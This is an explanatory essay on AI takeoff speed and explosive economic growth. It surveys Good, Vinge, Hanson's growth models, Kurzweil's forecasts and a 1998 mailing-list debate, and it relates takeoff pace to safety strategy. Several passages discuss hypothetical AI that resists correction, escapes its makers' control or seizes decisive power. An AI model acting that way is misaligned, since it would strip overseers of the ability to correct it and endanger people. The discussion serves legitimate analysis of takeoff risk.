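# Views on the economic impact of advanced AI and their bearing on safety strategy

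## What takeoff and economic growth mean, and why the pace matters for safety

In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff means the transition from AI with modest influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. Writers have disagreed since the 1990s about how it would happen. Some expect it to happen through markets, with many firms selling better and better systems as economic growth speeds up. Others expect a single system to surpass everyone else before the change shows up in any statistic. The disagreement matters for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because a plan that suits one of these futures can be useless in the other.

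### World output and doubling times

World output, or gross world product, is the total value of the goods and services that people and firms produce in a year. It came to roughly $180 trillion in 2025, adjusting for price differences between countries, and in this century it has grown by a little over 3% a year. Growth compounds, so modest differences in the rate turn into enormous differences in the level. The easiest way to see this is the doubling time, which for a yearly growth rate g is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. (At low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage comes close enough.)

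| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | 1.3 times today's |
| 9% | 8 years | 2.4 times |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

China's economy grew about 9% a year in its boom decades, and no large economy has sustained 19%. Forecasters usually reserve "explosive growth" for 30% a year or more, about ten times the recent global rate. At 100%, the world's yearly output would rise as much in one year as it had in all of prior history.

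Nothing like that is visible yet. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported in October that the International Monetary Fund expected world growth of 3.1% for the year, with economies lifted by the AI investment boom offsetting those hurt by the Middle East conflict. AI already affects the forecast, but at that rate the world economy would still take about 23 years to double.

### The intelligence explosion

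The main reason to expect anything faster comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In his IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would then no longer need to work.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how people might build a machine that could design a better one. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, building one with the intelligence of a human baby would probably just require spending many times more, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage on top. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected unemployment to result, and thought the machines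 would have to offer economic advice to make up for the problems they had caused. He guessed the date would be 1978.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the version of the argument that later writers quote. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defines this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argues, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the line sometimes leave out this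 proviso, although most AI safety work is about how to meet it.

Good's premises are compatible with very different rates of progress. Suppose the first redesign takes twelve months. If every later one takes half as long as the one before, the endless series finishes within 24 months (12 + 6 + 3 + …), and all but the first five redesigns fall in the final month. If every redesign takes twelve months and brings the same percentage gain, progress is exponential and there is no explosion. If the easy improvements come first, so that each redesign takes 50% longer than the last, the fifth takes about five years. In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), an early and influential writer on AI risk, called the quantity missing from Good's argument the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning roughly how much more intelligence a system gains by using its existing intelligence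 to improve itself. He also remarked on how little formal work anyone had done on Good's thesis.

In a note at the end of Good's 1962 essay, the book's editor raised an early doubt about those returns. The editor thought some problems, such as psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a long time to make headway. The example is dated, but the worry is still relevant. People now call it the bottleneck objection, which holds that an input that improves slowly limits the whole process, however fast the other inputs improve.

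The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge put a pace on the explosion in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be "much more rapid" and will produce still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He supported this with an analogy to evolution. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left animals. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution and to surprise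 even the researchers involved, and he expected the human era to end a month or two later, or perhaps a day or two.

The analogy supports the direction of the claim much better than its size. People have long been able to solve problems faster than natural selection does, yet for most of that time their output barely grew. Vinge himself expected a visible run-up in which automation would take over higher and higher levels of work. He also described a world where the runaway never comes, because engineers fail to automate the design work that better hardware demands. In that world, people build some very powerful computers, but progress then ends.

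### Hard and soft takeoff

A hard (or fast) takeoff lasts hours to months. Parliaments, courts and regulators often need longer than that to act, so the world has to rely on the rules and safeguards already in place when the takeoff starts. A soft (or slow) takeoff lasts years or longer, which gives institutions time to notice and react. "Foom" is the informal name for a fast intelligence explosion inside one project.

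Writers draw the lines between takeoff speeds in different places. *AI takeoff*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, counts anything from minutes to months as hard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it lasts minutes to days, "moderate" if it lasts months to years, and "slow" if it lasts decades to centuries, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). Vinge drew his own line between soft and hard takeoffs some years after his 1993 essay. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff by output, as a four-year doubling of world output that comes before the first one-year doubling. Even in this "slow" takeoff, output would double about six times as fast as it does today, as the table shows.

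Takeoff speed also differs from a timeline, which is the wait until some milestone, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI are now combining a very short timeline to AGI with a very long wait before AGI transforms the real world. These people would agree with those who are more alarmed on when AGI will arrive, but disagree with them about what happens afterward.

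### Capability, diffusion and power

Treating takeoff as one curve causes a lot of confusion because it combines AI capability, diffusion and power. AI capability is what the best existing system can do, whether or not anyone outside its developer can use it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households after its invention. Power concerns which companies, states and perhaps AI systems can impose decisions on others. Each can change gradually or abruptly, and they need not change together.

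Suppose a company automates its AI research in January, and by June it has systems far beyond anyone else's, which it keeps in-house. AI capability has jumped, but world output still grows by 3% that year because no factory, hospital or office has changed how it works. Whether the company has also become much more powerful depends on what it can do with its lead. If the new systems can design weapons or break into every rival's computers, the company may have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world, even with ordinary economic growth. If a competitor catches up in August, the balance of power may stay about the same.

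Sarma and colleagues at RAND distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it measurably affects society. They cite research on the electrification of American manufacturing, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Software can spread faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, though signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory around a new motor. The RAND team also allows that sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment, in which case the old lags would be a poor guide. Because a capability can exist years before its effects appear, a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

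Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post adds a measure that falls between capability and diffusion, the speed of progress in physical technology. It supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and considers how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would then bring. On the classic fast view, AI first improves itself for some months to a level far beyond human, while physical technology hardly advances. Centuries' worth of inventions then arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop cannot get going until machines also automate the physical side of making AI, so people see factories and hardware change before the fully automated scientist exists. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect AI to speed research up modestly,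 or merely to keep it from slowing down. This measure has an advantage over output because new weapons and industries can change who holds power well before they add much to the world's total production.

### Four questions that turn on the pace

The pace of takeoff affects how much warning people get. In a gradual takeoff, weaker systems reach the market first, so people see them take over jobs and cause accidents before stronger ones arrive. If the rapid progress happens inside a laboratory, outsiders see little of it until the developer deploys the systems, and output statistics give almost no warning. Sarma and colleagues therefore want AI capabilities to guide safety and security policy, and economic data to guide labour and education policy, where there is more time to adjust. They suggest tripwires, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own, or the automation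 of more than half of AI research. The research tripwire would be hard for outsiders to monitor because AI companies hold the best data on it.

**The pace of takeoff affects whether people can correct their mistakes.** Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. If the first ultraintelligent machine arrives abruptly, it has to be aligned already, because a machine that far surpasses its makers may not let them try again. This is why Good's proviso matters. If takeoff lasted twenty years, engineers could make their mistakes on many generations of weaker systems first. LessWrong's *AI takeoff* favors a soft takeoff for this reason, since people who keep control of the process have a better chance of ending up with Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's early term for AI whose goals are reliably good for people.

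The early failures seen in a slow takeoff are more useful for safety the more they resemble the failures of stronger systems. No number of earlier tests would catch a flaw that appears only once a system can resist correction. Competition among many developers could also leave them with little reason to fix problems, even if a slow takeoff gives them time. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous models.

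The pace of takeoff can affect whether one actor ends up holding power or many do, because a head start gives a larger technological lead when technology advances faster. A six-month head start amounts to half a year of progress at today's pace, which rivals can tolerate, but fifty years of progress at a hundred times that pace. Cotra argues similarly in the Planned Obsolescence post that if six months in AI becomes centuries in weapons technology, the leading country can probably impose its will on everyone else. Good saw the problem in 1962 but was surprisingly unconcerned. He expected an American and a Russian machine to communicate by satellite and decide to merge, and he ultimately wanted a single machine under the United Nations because several might come into conflict. If one actor wins, the outcome depends almost entirely on the goals of that actor and its AI, whereas with many actors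 the danger shifts to conflict among them and to the effects of competition on people whose labour no longer earns much.

The pace of takeoff affects which safety work is worth doing early. If takeoff is abrupt, alignment methods and anything else needed during it must be ready beforehand. If it is gradual, researchers can leave much of the work until they have the actual systems to study, and some of what they do now will turn out to address the wrong designs. Early work also includes problems other than alignment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the premise that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of development into years or months, and it treats AI takeover as one of several grand challenges.

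Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives concrete examples of how the choice of work depends on the time left until AGI. Detailed plans built on existing techniques are most useful if the wait is short. Building a safety research community in China and backing candidates for junior political office, who need years to rise, are more useful if it is long. The length of the wait and the length of the takeoff can favor different strategies. A ten-year wait followed by a three-month takeoff would favor slowly building institutions, but would still leave almost no room for trial and error once the takeoff began.

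## Early growth forecasts by Hanson and Kurzweil, 1998 to 2008

Good and Vinge argued that machines might design better machines. Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years in AI research, asked instead what would make economic output grow explosively. Between 1998 and 2000 he developed three models with conflicting results. In one, fast growth arrives around 2150, and Hanson gave reasons why no single technology was likely to bring it forward. In another, the growth rate rises tenfold once machines can do people's jobs. The third suggests that the world economy could come to double every couple of weeks. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave his own estimates of the growth that accelerating technology would bring, with much less economics behind them.

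### Investment, bottlenecks and the year 2150

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, treats growth as the outcome of a market for investment. By a singularity he means very fast growth in consumption per person. Capital covers anything that helps make products, including skills and knowledge. Three relations hold the model together:

- Investors supply capital at a return r = p + a·g. Here p is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the growth of consumption per person, and a measures aversion to risk. People who expect to be richer later want more in exchange for giving something up now.
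- Users of capital pay r = i·A. Here A is the total return on invested capital, and i, which Hanson calls internality, is the share of that return the investor keeps. The rest leaks to others, such as rivals who copy an invention.
- Total growth has to satisfy g + n = s·A, where n is population growth and s is the fraction of the world's capital that goes into making more capital.

Setting the two expressions for r equal gives i·A = p + a·g. Since g = s·A − n, this becomes i·A = p + a·s·A − a·n, and therefore

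A = (p − a·n) / (i − a·s).

Putting that back into g = s·A − n gives

g = (s·p − i·n) / (i − a·s).

(The paper prints a slightly different formula for g. When a = 1, the printed version gives total growth, g + n, instead of growth per person. The slip doesn't affect the argument, because both versions shoot up at the same point.)

Hanson used p = 3%, n = 1.4% and a = 1, and chose i = 0.5 "somewhat arbitrarily". With those values the formulas give:

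| Savings s | Total return A | Market return r | Growth per person g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 (1995) | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 0.45 | 32% | 16% | 13% |
| 0.48 | 80% | 40% | 37% |
| 0.49 | 160% | 80% | 77% |

Almost all of the effect on growth comes from the last few percentage points of saving. A one-point rise in A raises the return that investors receive by i points. It also speeds up growth, which raises the return they demand by a·s points. As s approaches i, the two increases nearly cancel, and people's reluctance to save stops holding growth back.

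But saving more cannot by itself produce the 77% growth in the bottom row. At that rate, even the least profitable project that anyone funds has to return 160% a year, and only technology can supply enough projects that good. Growth depends on the return on the marginal project worldwide, so it isn't enough for a technology to make some projects extremely profitable. Few people own the long-term right to a project nobody has started yet, so rivals race to be first. They start as soon as the project is barely worth doing, which uses up most of the extra profit.

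Hanson argued that bottlenecks limit the effect of any one technology. Production needs land, energy, specialised labour, distribution and regulatory approval, among other things, and a dramatic improvement in one of these usually improves the final product only a little. Free electricity generation would have had a minor effect in the short term, he argued, because consumers paid mostly for distribution. Computers were getting cheaper very fast, but training people who understood both computers and the field where they were applied was not. He concluded that one new technology was unlikely to push the economy quickly into its fast mode, though the accumulation of all new technologies might do so slowly.

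Hanson extrapolated the date from past values of s/i, which must approach 100% for explosive growth (when a = 1). He used the model to estimate these values from historical growth rates, getting 13% in 1750, 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. A straight line through them reaches 100% around 2150. This is a weak basis for a forecast, because the 1750 figure rests on two countries, and Hanson warned that its growth estimate was very crude. The ratio also hasn't kept rising. With world output growing 3.1% a year and population a little under 1%, the same formula now gives about 60%.

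The more durable part of the paper is its challenge to anyone who expects a particular technology to bring explosive growth sooner. Hanson wrote that they should explain in standard economic terms why it would raise the productivity of almost all forms of capital. Within months, he had a candidate technology of his own.

### Machines that do people's jobs

Labour goes into nearly everything, so a machine that can replace a worker in any job comes much closer to meeting that test than cheap electricity does. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper he first circulated in 1998, took a textbook growth model and added such machines. Output is

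Y = T · L^α · K^β · M^γ,

where T is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to substitute for them. While such machines cost more than they would earn, nobody builds any. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build as many as the economy can employ.

In steady growth, the model gives

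growth of Y = (growth of T + α × growth of human population + γ × rate of fall in computer prices) / (1 − β − γ).

Hanson set α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with technology improving 1% a year, population growing 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years (a continuous rate of 34.7%). Before machine intelligence:

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / 0.48 = 4.3% a year, a doubling every 16 years.

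Afterwards human population no longer matters to growth, and labour's 0.25 joins the computers' 0.02:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / 0.23 = 45% a year, a doubling every 18 months.

(The 45% is an instantaneous rate, which compounds to about 57% over a year.) The numerator grows about fivefold, because falling computer prices now cheapen labour as well as computing. The denominator roughly halves, because the economy can now invest its output in more workers, which it couldn't do when workers took twenty years to raise.

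Wages rise with output per person as long as people do the work, because machines complement them. After the switch to machine workers, a person can't earn more than a machine that does the same job, so wages fall as fast as computer prices, by half every two years, and could drop below what a human needs to live on. On these figures, the number of machine workers doubles in under eleven months, faster than output, so consumption per machine falls too. People who own a constant share of the world's capital get rapidly richer throughout.

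Hanson also worked out a version without the sudden switch. He ranked jobs by how large an advantage humans have in them and assumed that computers take the jobs with the smallest advantage first. Each job a computer takes makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, so automation can raise wages for a long time before it lowers them. The change can still be quick. If the human advantage at the 75th percentile job is three times that at the 25th, machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years, assuming output per person grows 22% a year over that period.

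Hanson called his parameters conservative, and in some ways they are. In the main model, technology improves no faster when the economy booms. When he let it improve with experience, a very small amount of automation had a drastic effect. Cutting the human share from 0.25 to 0.241 reduced the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth became impossible and the growth rate kept rising. This sensitivity partly reflects how close his other parameters already were to that threshold, and he sensibly didn't base his argument on it. Other assumptions favor fast growth. New capital of every kind appears instantly and never wears out, and computer prices keep halving at a steady rate.

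The biggest disagreement with the 2150 paper is about bottlenecks. The model's exponents add up to 0.77, and the remaining 0.23 can represent fixed inputs such as land. In this kind of equation, a fixed input slows growth but never stops it, however scarce it becomes relative to other inputs. The model therefore assumes a mild form of Hanson's earlier objection without really answering it. Later automation models let scarce inputs limit growth more. Hanson did try adding one bottleneck, work that customers want a human to do. If such jobs keep a share of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages rise with the economy after all.

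### Hunting, farming, industry and a possible fourth mode

Hanson's remaining model has no machines in it. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised heavily in 2000, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Open Philanthropy, in an essay on the same subject, credits him as the first to look at output, as opposed to population, over such a stretch. His preferred fit combines three periods of steady exponential growth:

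| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

The mode before hunting is the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years. Hanson also estimates how sharply one mode gives way to the next. Farming replaced hunting abruptly, presumably because the two compete for land and labour. Industry replaced farming gradually, so when Hanson wrote, the world economy still took about 15 years to double, much longer than the industrial mode's own doubling time of 6.3 years.

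Hanson then extrapolated that if another growth mode follows, with a speed-up like one of the earlier three, output would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In his illustration, the transition first shows up in 2041, when the growth rate is 6% higher than before (not six percentage points higher). By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040. Anyone relying on output statistics would get a few years' warning at best, and in the first of those years growth would look like that of an ordinary good year.

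Three cases are a small sample, and only two of them are transitions between economies, since brain size isn't economic output. If we treat those two speed-ups as random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% prediction interval for the next one gives a doubling time of between about a day and about six months. This assumes that there will be a next growth mode, which we can't infer from a sample that includes only transitions that happened.

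The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. A sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well as Hanson's preferred curve, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%. Applying the same reasoning to that sum gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Hanson also checked both curves using only data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and his preferred curve predicted 22-fold. Actual growth was 37-fold. His preferred curve also put the full arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded, reasonably, that the method is worse at predicting dates than growth rates.

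If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Both dates had already passed when Hanson wrote. To get a future date, he had to use the sixteen doublings of brain size, which gives 2072, or count doublings differently, which gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

The data are also shaky. For most of the period, the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred output from population estimates, and one of his series included a factor of four for better product quality since 1800. Someone replying to Hanson on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists, was alarmed by this factor. Hanson had already tried a series without it in his draft at the time, and the fit then showed a change of mode around 691,000 BC with a speed-up of only about ten times. He later replaced the oldest population figures.

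*A note on historical economic growth* points out that growth since the Industrial Revolution could reflect a new mode, as in Hanson's model, or the latest stretch of one continuous acceleration. Hanson tested a simple version of continuous acceleration, a curve that reaches infinity in 2004, and it had an average error of 10%. This counts less against continuous acceleration in general than against that particular curve, because Hanson's own fit has eight adjustable parameters for 54 data points and the simple curve has two or three.

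Hanson's forecasts varied in both timing and confidence. In June 1998, the month the 2150 paper appeared, Hanson (1998) told the Extropians list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that a faster growth mode might come within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) told the same list that he was now basically predicting a singularity within a century. A later abstract of the growth-modes paper says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. By 2004, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2004), he gave a doubling time of seven to sixteen days and called the prediction remarkably precise. The abstract's weaker wording seems about right, given how few cases the forecast is based on.

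In 2008 Hanson combined the historical pattern with the economics of machine labour in an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. *Economics Of The Singularity* gives past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times and a next doubling time of a week to a month. Dividing the article's 15-year doubling time by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. The published range roughly matches the result of using the 6.3-year doubling time from the 2000 fit instead. The published opening says that Hanson expects a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson remarked on his blog that this was a bit too bold, and that his last draft had said only that such a break "may" come and be just as dramatic.

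Hanson's economic argument gives a better reason to think machine labour might cause the break than the growth curves do. Wages directly account for about two thirds of income in rich countries, whereas even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of manufacturing capital, which makes up less than a tenth of American output. Hanson pictured human tasks as land and machine tasks as a rising sea. If many jobs lie on a plateau at about the same height, a small rise floods them all, and he expected such a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were copies of human brains. His forecast requires only that machines do most mental work as well as people do, not that they keep getting smarter. In his replies, Yudkowsky challenged Hanson for leaving out these further gains in intelligence.

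### Kurzweil's growth figures

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so the overall rate of progress doubles about every decade. By this estimate, the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He applied the same rule to the economy. Policymakers, he wrote, treated 3.5% a year as the fastest safe growth rate for the United States, but the economy could grow faster without inflation, and the underlying rate would keep doubling roughly every ten years. He calculated that share prices should triple once investors understood this.

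The economist Arnold Kling (2005) used the rule to make a testable forecast in *Kurzweilomics*. If productivity grew 3.5% a year in the decade ending in 2005, he reasoned, it should grow 7% a year in the next decade and 14% a year in the decade ending in 2025. Output per worker would by then be more than seven times higher. Under the same rule, growth would reach 28% a year in the following decade, which is close to explosive growth.

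The growth Kurzweil forecast in his 2001 essay didn't happen. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), by the American think tank FAI, compared the essay with American growth from 2002 to 2024 and found that growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic recession. Kurzweil's explanation in 2024 was that output statistics miss most of the value of information products, many of which are free. A smartphone counts for a few hundred dollars, although no amount of money could have bought its abilities in 1965. This explanation is surely partly right, but it gives up the original claim, which was about measured growth. And as FAI points out, a government can't pay its debts out of value that never appears in a taxable transaction.

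Hanson's machine-labour formula gives a simpler explanation. If computers make up 2% of the economy's inputs and their prices halve every two years, they add only about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth. Doubling the rate at which computing improves would add another 1.4 points. If computers did all the labour, the original rate of price decline would add about 41 points. Kurzweil extrapolated the speed of computing, but output depends most on how much of the work computers can do.

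### Accepting uploads, taxing them or delaying them

Kurzweil took the dangers of new technology seriously but opposed the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal to give up whole fields of it. He thought this would be economic suicide in a competitive world and would drive research underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He preferred narrow bans, such as one on machines that can replicate in the natural environment, along with regulation and technical defences.

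Hanson bases his policy conclusions on a more detailed scenario from *If Uploads Come First* (1994), in which people learn to scan a brain and run it as software before they can write human-level AI from scratch. Such an upload can copy itself, and the copy can start work immediately. An upload who works as a contract lawyer, for example, may agree to another copy whenever its wages would cover the loan for its hardware and still leave it a life worth living. If even a few uploads think this way, they will drive wages in the trade down to the lowest that any of them accepts, and human lawyers will have to compete with that. Total wealth still rises, so a person who owns a broad mix of assets can stop working and grow richer.

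He therefore advised people to diversify out of their own labour into assets such as shares and property, and wanted society to accept uploads. If voters demanded protection, politicians should tax uploads and their copies and compensate the losers. This would slow the growth of wealth but not prevent it. He admitted that political systems often fail to find such bargains, and that, measured per copy, this one would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

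Hanson opposed delaying uploads because a ban in one country would just move the work to another, and because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. When uploads did arrive, the first few could then run faster and copy themselves more cheaply, and might fill almost every kind of job before anyone else had a chance. The transition would be more sudden and more unequal, with a greater risk of military and social instability. Hanson even encouraged technologists to speed up upload research. His argument depends on supporting technology advancing quickly while uploading is delayed, and he thought that delaying nanotechnology would have the opposite effect. The argument also omits the possible benefits of delay. His favourable outcome requires people to own diversified assets and laws to let uploads borrow and repay, and both take time to put in place.

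Hanson addressed the danger of a violent takeover by comparing uploads to short people, who could in principle conspire to kill tall people but never do, because they have tall friends and don't know who would be targeted next. He argued that wars happen between separate groups, so the way to keep the peace was to let uploads live, work and trade among ordinary people, and not to banish them, enslave them or tax them especially heavily. In a footnote he extended this argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

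The comparison is weakest on the point that matters most for AI safety, because short and tall people have much the same values and abilities. Hanson predicts in his essay that competition will quickly select uploads with extreme values, and that some uploads will run hundreds of times faster than a human brain. An AI that engineers design from scratch need not start with human values. In 2008 Hanson repeated that well-integrated robots would be unlikely to exterminate people, and that a ban would only create a black market without draconian worldwide enforcement. He also expected fast machine minds to hold the key positions of authority and to marginalize slow human committees and regulators. Humans living off their investments would then depend on those machines to keep respecting human property.

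## The 1998 mailing-list debate on superintelligence and the economy

While Hanson was working on his growth models, he wanted to know whether Vinge's much faster scenario had a proper argument behind it. Hanson (1998) complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He therefore invited 34 people to criticise the idea in writing. Thirteen did so, including Hanson, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could continue the argument on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Hanson had also invited I. J. Good and two fellow economists, Brad De Long and Hal Varian, but none contributed.

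### Why the economy might slow a superintelligence down

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI but doubted that anything far smarter would quickly follow. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that many human-level minds were already studying intelligence and hadn't managed to raise it, and that even a very fast mind would have to wait for the results of experiments. Even if a superintelligence did appear suddenly, it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to change much, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

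His argument depends on how long a superintelligence would need the existing economy. More made an exception for a world that already had advanced robotics and full nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). Vinge thought superhuman minds would plausibly soon have their own infrastructure and not depend much on the people they left behind. If so, slow institutions would delay the change only until that infrastructure existed.

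In his comment, Hanson argued that if machines get smarter or faster once, some kinds of production get cheaper once, and world output jumps to a higher level. Output doesn't necessarily grow faster afterwards. If smarter machines made the whole economy 50% more productive overnight, for example, the world would gain about fourteen years of growth at 3% a year, then go back to growing at that rate.

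This argument works well against the view that a single improvement would cause an explosion, but Good and Vinge expected a chain of improvements, each producing the next. Hanson countered that people make the easiest improvements first. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the twentieth century, but without accelerating. Computers had made chip engineers far more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, because the chips also became harder to design. These examples show that better designers don't automatically bring faster progress, but they are weaker evidence about designers who can rewrite their own minds.

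Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, considered whether one group could pull away from the rest. If technology builds on itself faster than knowledge of it spreads, the gaps between groups grow exponentially. But he saw strong forces limiting those gaps. Scientists publish their results, advanced groups gain by trading with less advanced ones, and newer technologies seemed to be reaching the public faster than older ones had. A group also needs specialists in many fields to stay ahead in all of them. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep advancing indefinitely was between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy in size.

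Sandberg also described what the first owner of a technology would need to control everyone else. The owner would have to be far enough ahead to stop rivals from developing anything similar, able to detect their attempts, and willing to act even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally. The United States built nuclear weapons first but couldn't control their development worldwide. Sandberg thought superintelligence was unlikely to be different, since there would be competing groups and early prototypes. His minimum group size is the weaker part of the argument, because it counts human specialists, and a company that could run thousands of AI specialists might need very few people.

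### Predicting a superintelligence from its makers' values

Vinge had written that people could not know what would come after the singularity. Bostrom objected that people would then have no reason to try to make it go well, since they couldn't anticipate the effects of their actions. He thought they could predict a good deal from the values of whoever built the first superintelligence. The superintelligence would have enormous power to reshape the world to suit its values, so the future would probably follow one of a few "tracks", each ending in a world that contained as much as possible of whatever the builders wanted.

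Bostrom rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being would revolt and choose a worthier purpose, because such a being need not have a human psychology. It could happily turn the matter of the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a thing. He wrote that a superintelligence might end up with unintended values, but only if someone made a serious mistake. Later alignment researchers have usually worried that such a mistake is easy to make, because nobody knows a reliable way to give a machine the values its makers intend.

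If several independent agents competed, Bostrom added, economics would help to predict their behaviour. He suspected there might be only one.

### Vinge's ranking of the possibilities

In a message that Hanson posted on 16 September, Vinge sorted the possibilities into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He then ranked some particular scenarios by likelihood, while calling it foolish to bet:

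1. A very hard takeoff in computer systems made of many small, distributed parts.
2. No singularity, because people never learn to manage complex software.
3. Intelligence amplification, in which technology makes people smarter, tied with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its machines merging into one global organism.

Vinge expected Metaman to bring a very gentle takeoff, and agreed that intelligence amplification might develop slowly before becoming explosive. He therefore thought both a sudden change and no change at all were more likely than the gradual routes.

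For the second scenario, Vinge invented "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. If hardware doubles every two years, software then improves linearly, by a fixed amount every two years. Vinge used the law, without claiming it was true, to work out which signs to watch for. Repeated disasters with large software systems would point towards the law. Lasting technological unemployment, or research groups no longer running short of scientists and engineers, would point towards a singularity.

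Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff, which he thought would be "ever so much safer". His worst case was a hard takeoff during an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to achieve superintelligence would win for good. They would spy on each other with ever better technology, and in the final hours of the race both would take enormous risks. He thought this might be "a real extinction event". He offered no plan for preventing it, except to compare unfolding events with the scenarios and take part as constructively as possible.

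Hanson was disappointed. He conceded on the list that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean little more than that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Vinge had dramatic opinions about how fast those changes would be but wouldn't defend them in detail, which left that to Yudkowsky, who was eager to do it.

### Sudden breakthroughs or many small improvements

Hanson had made timing the central issue on the first full day of discussion. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), he observed that most people would accept radical change over a billion years, whereas Vinge thought it likely within a few years of the first superhuman AI. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster. He objected that growth had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become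 much faster over the past century without much effect on growth.

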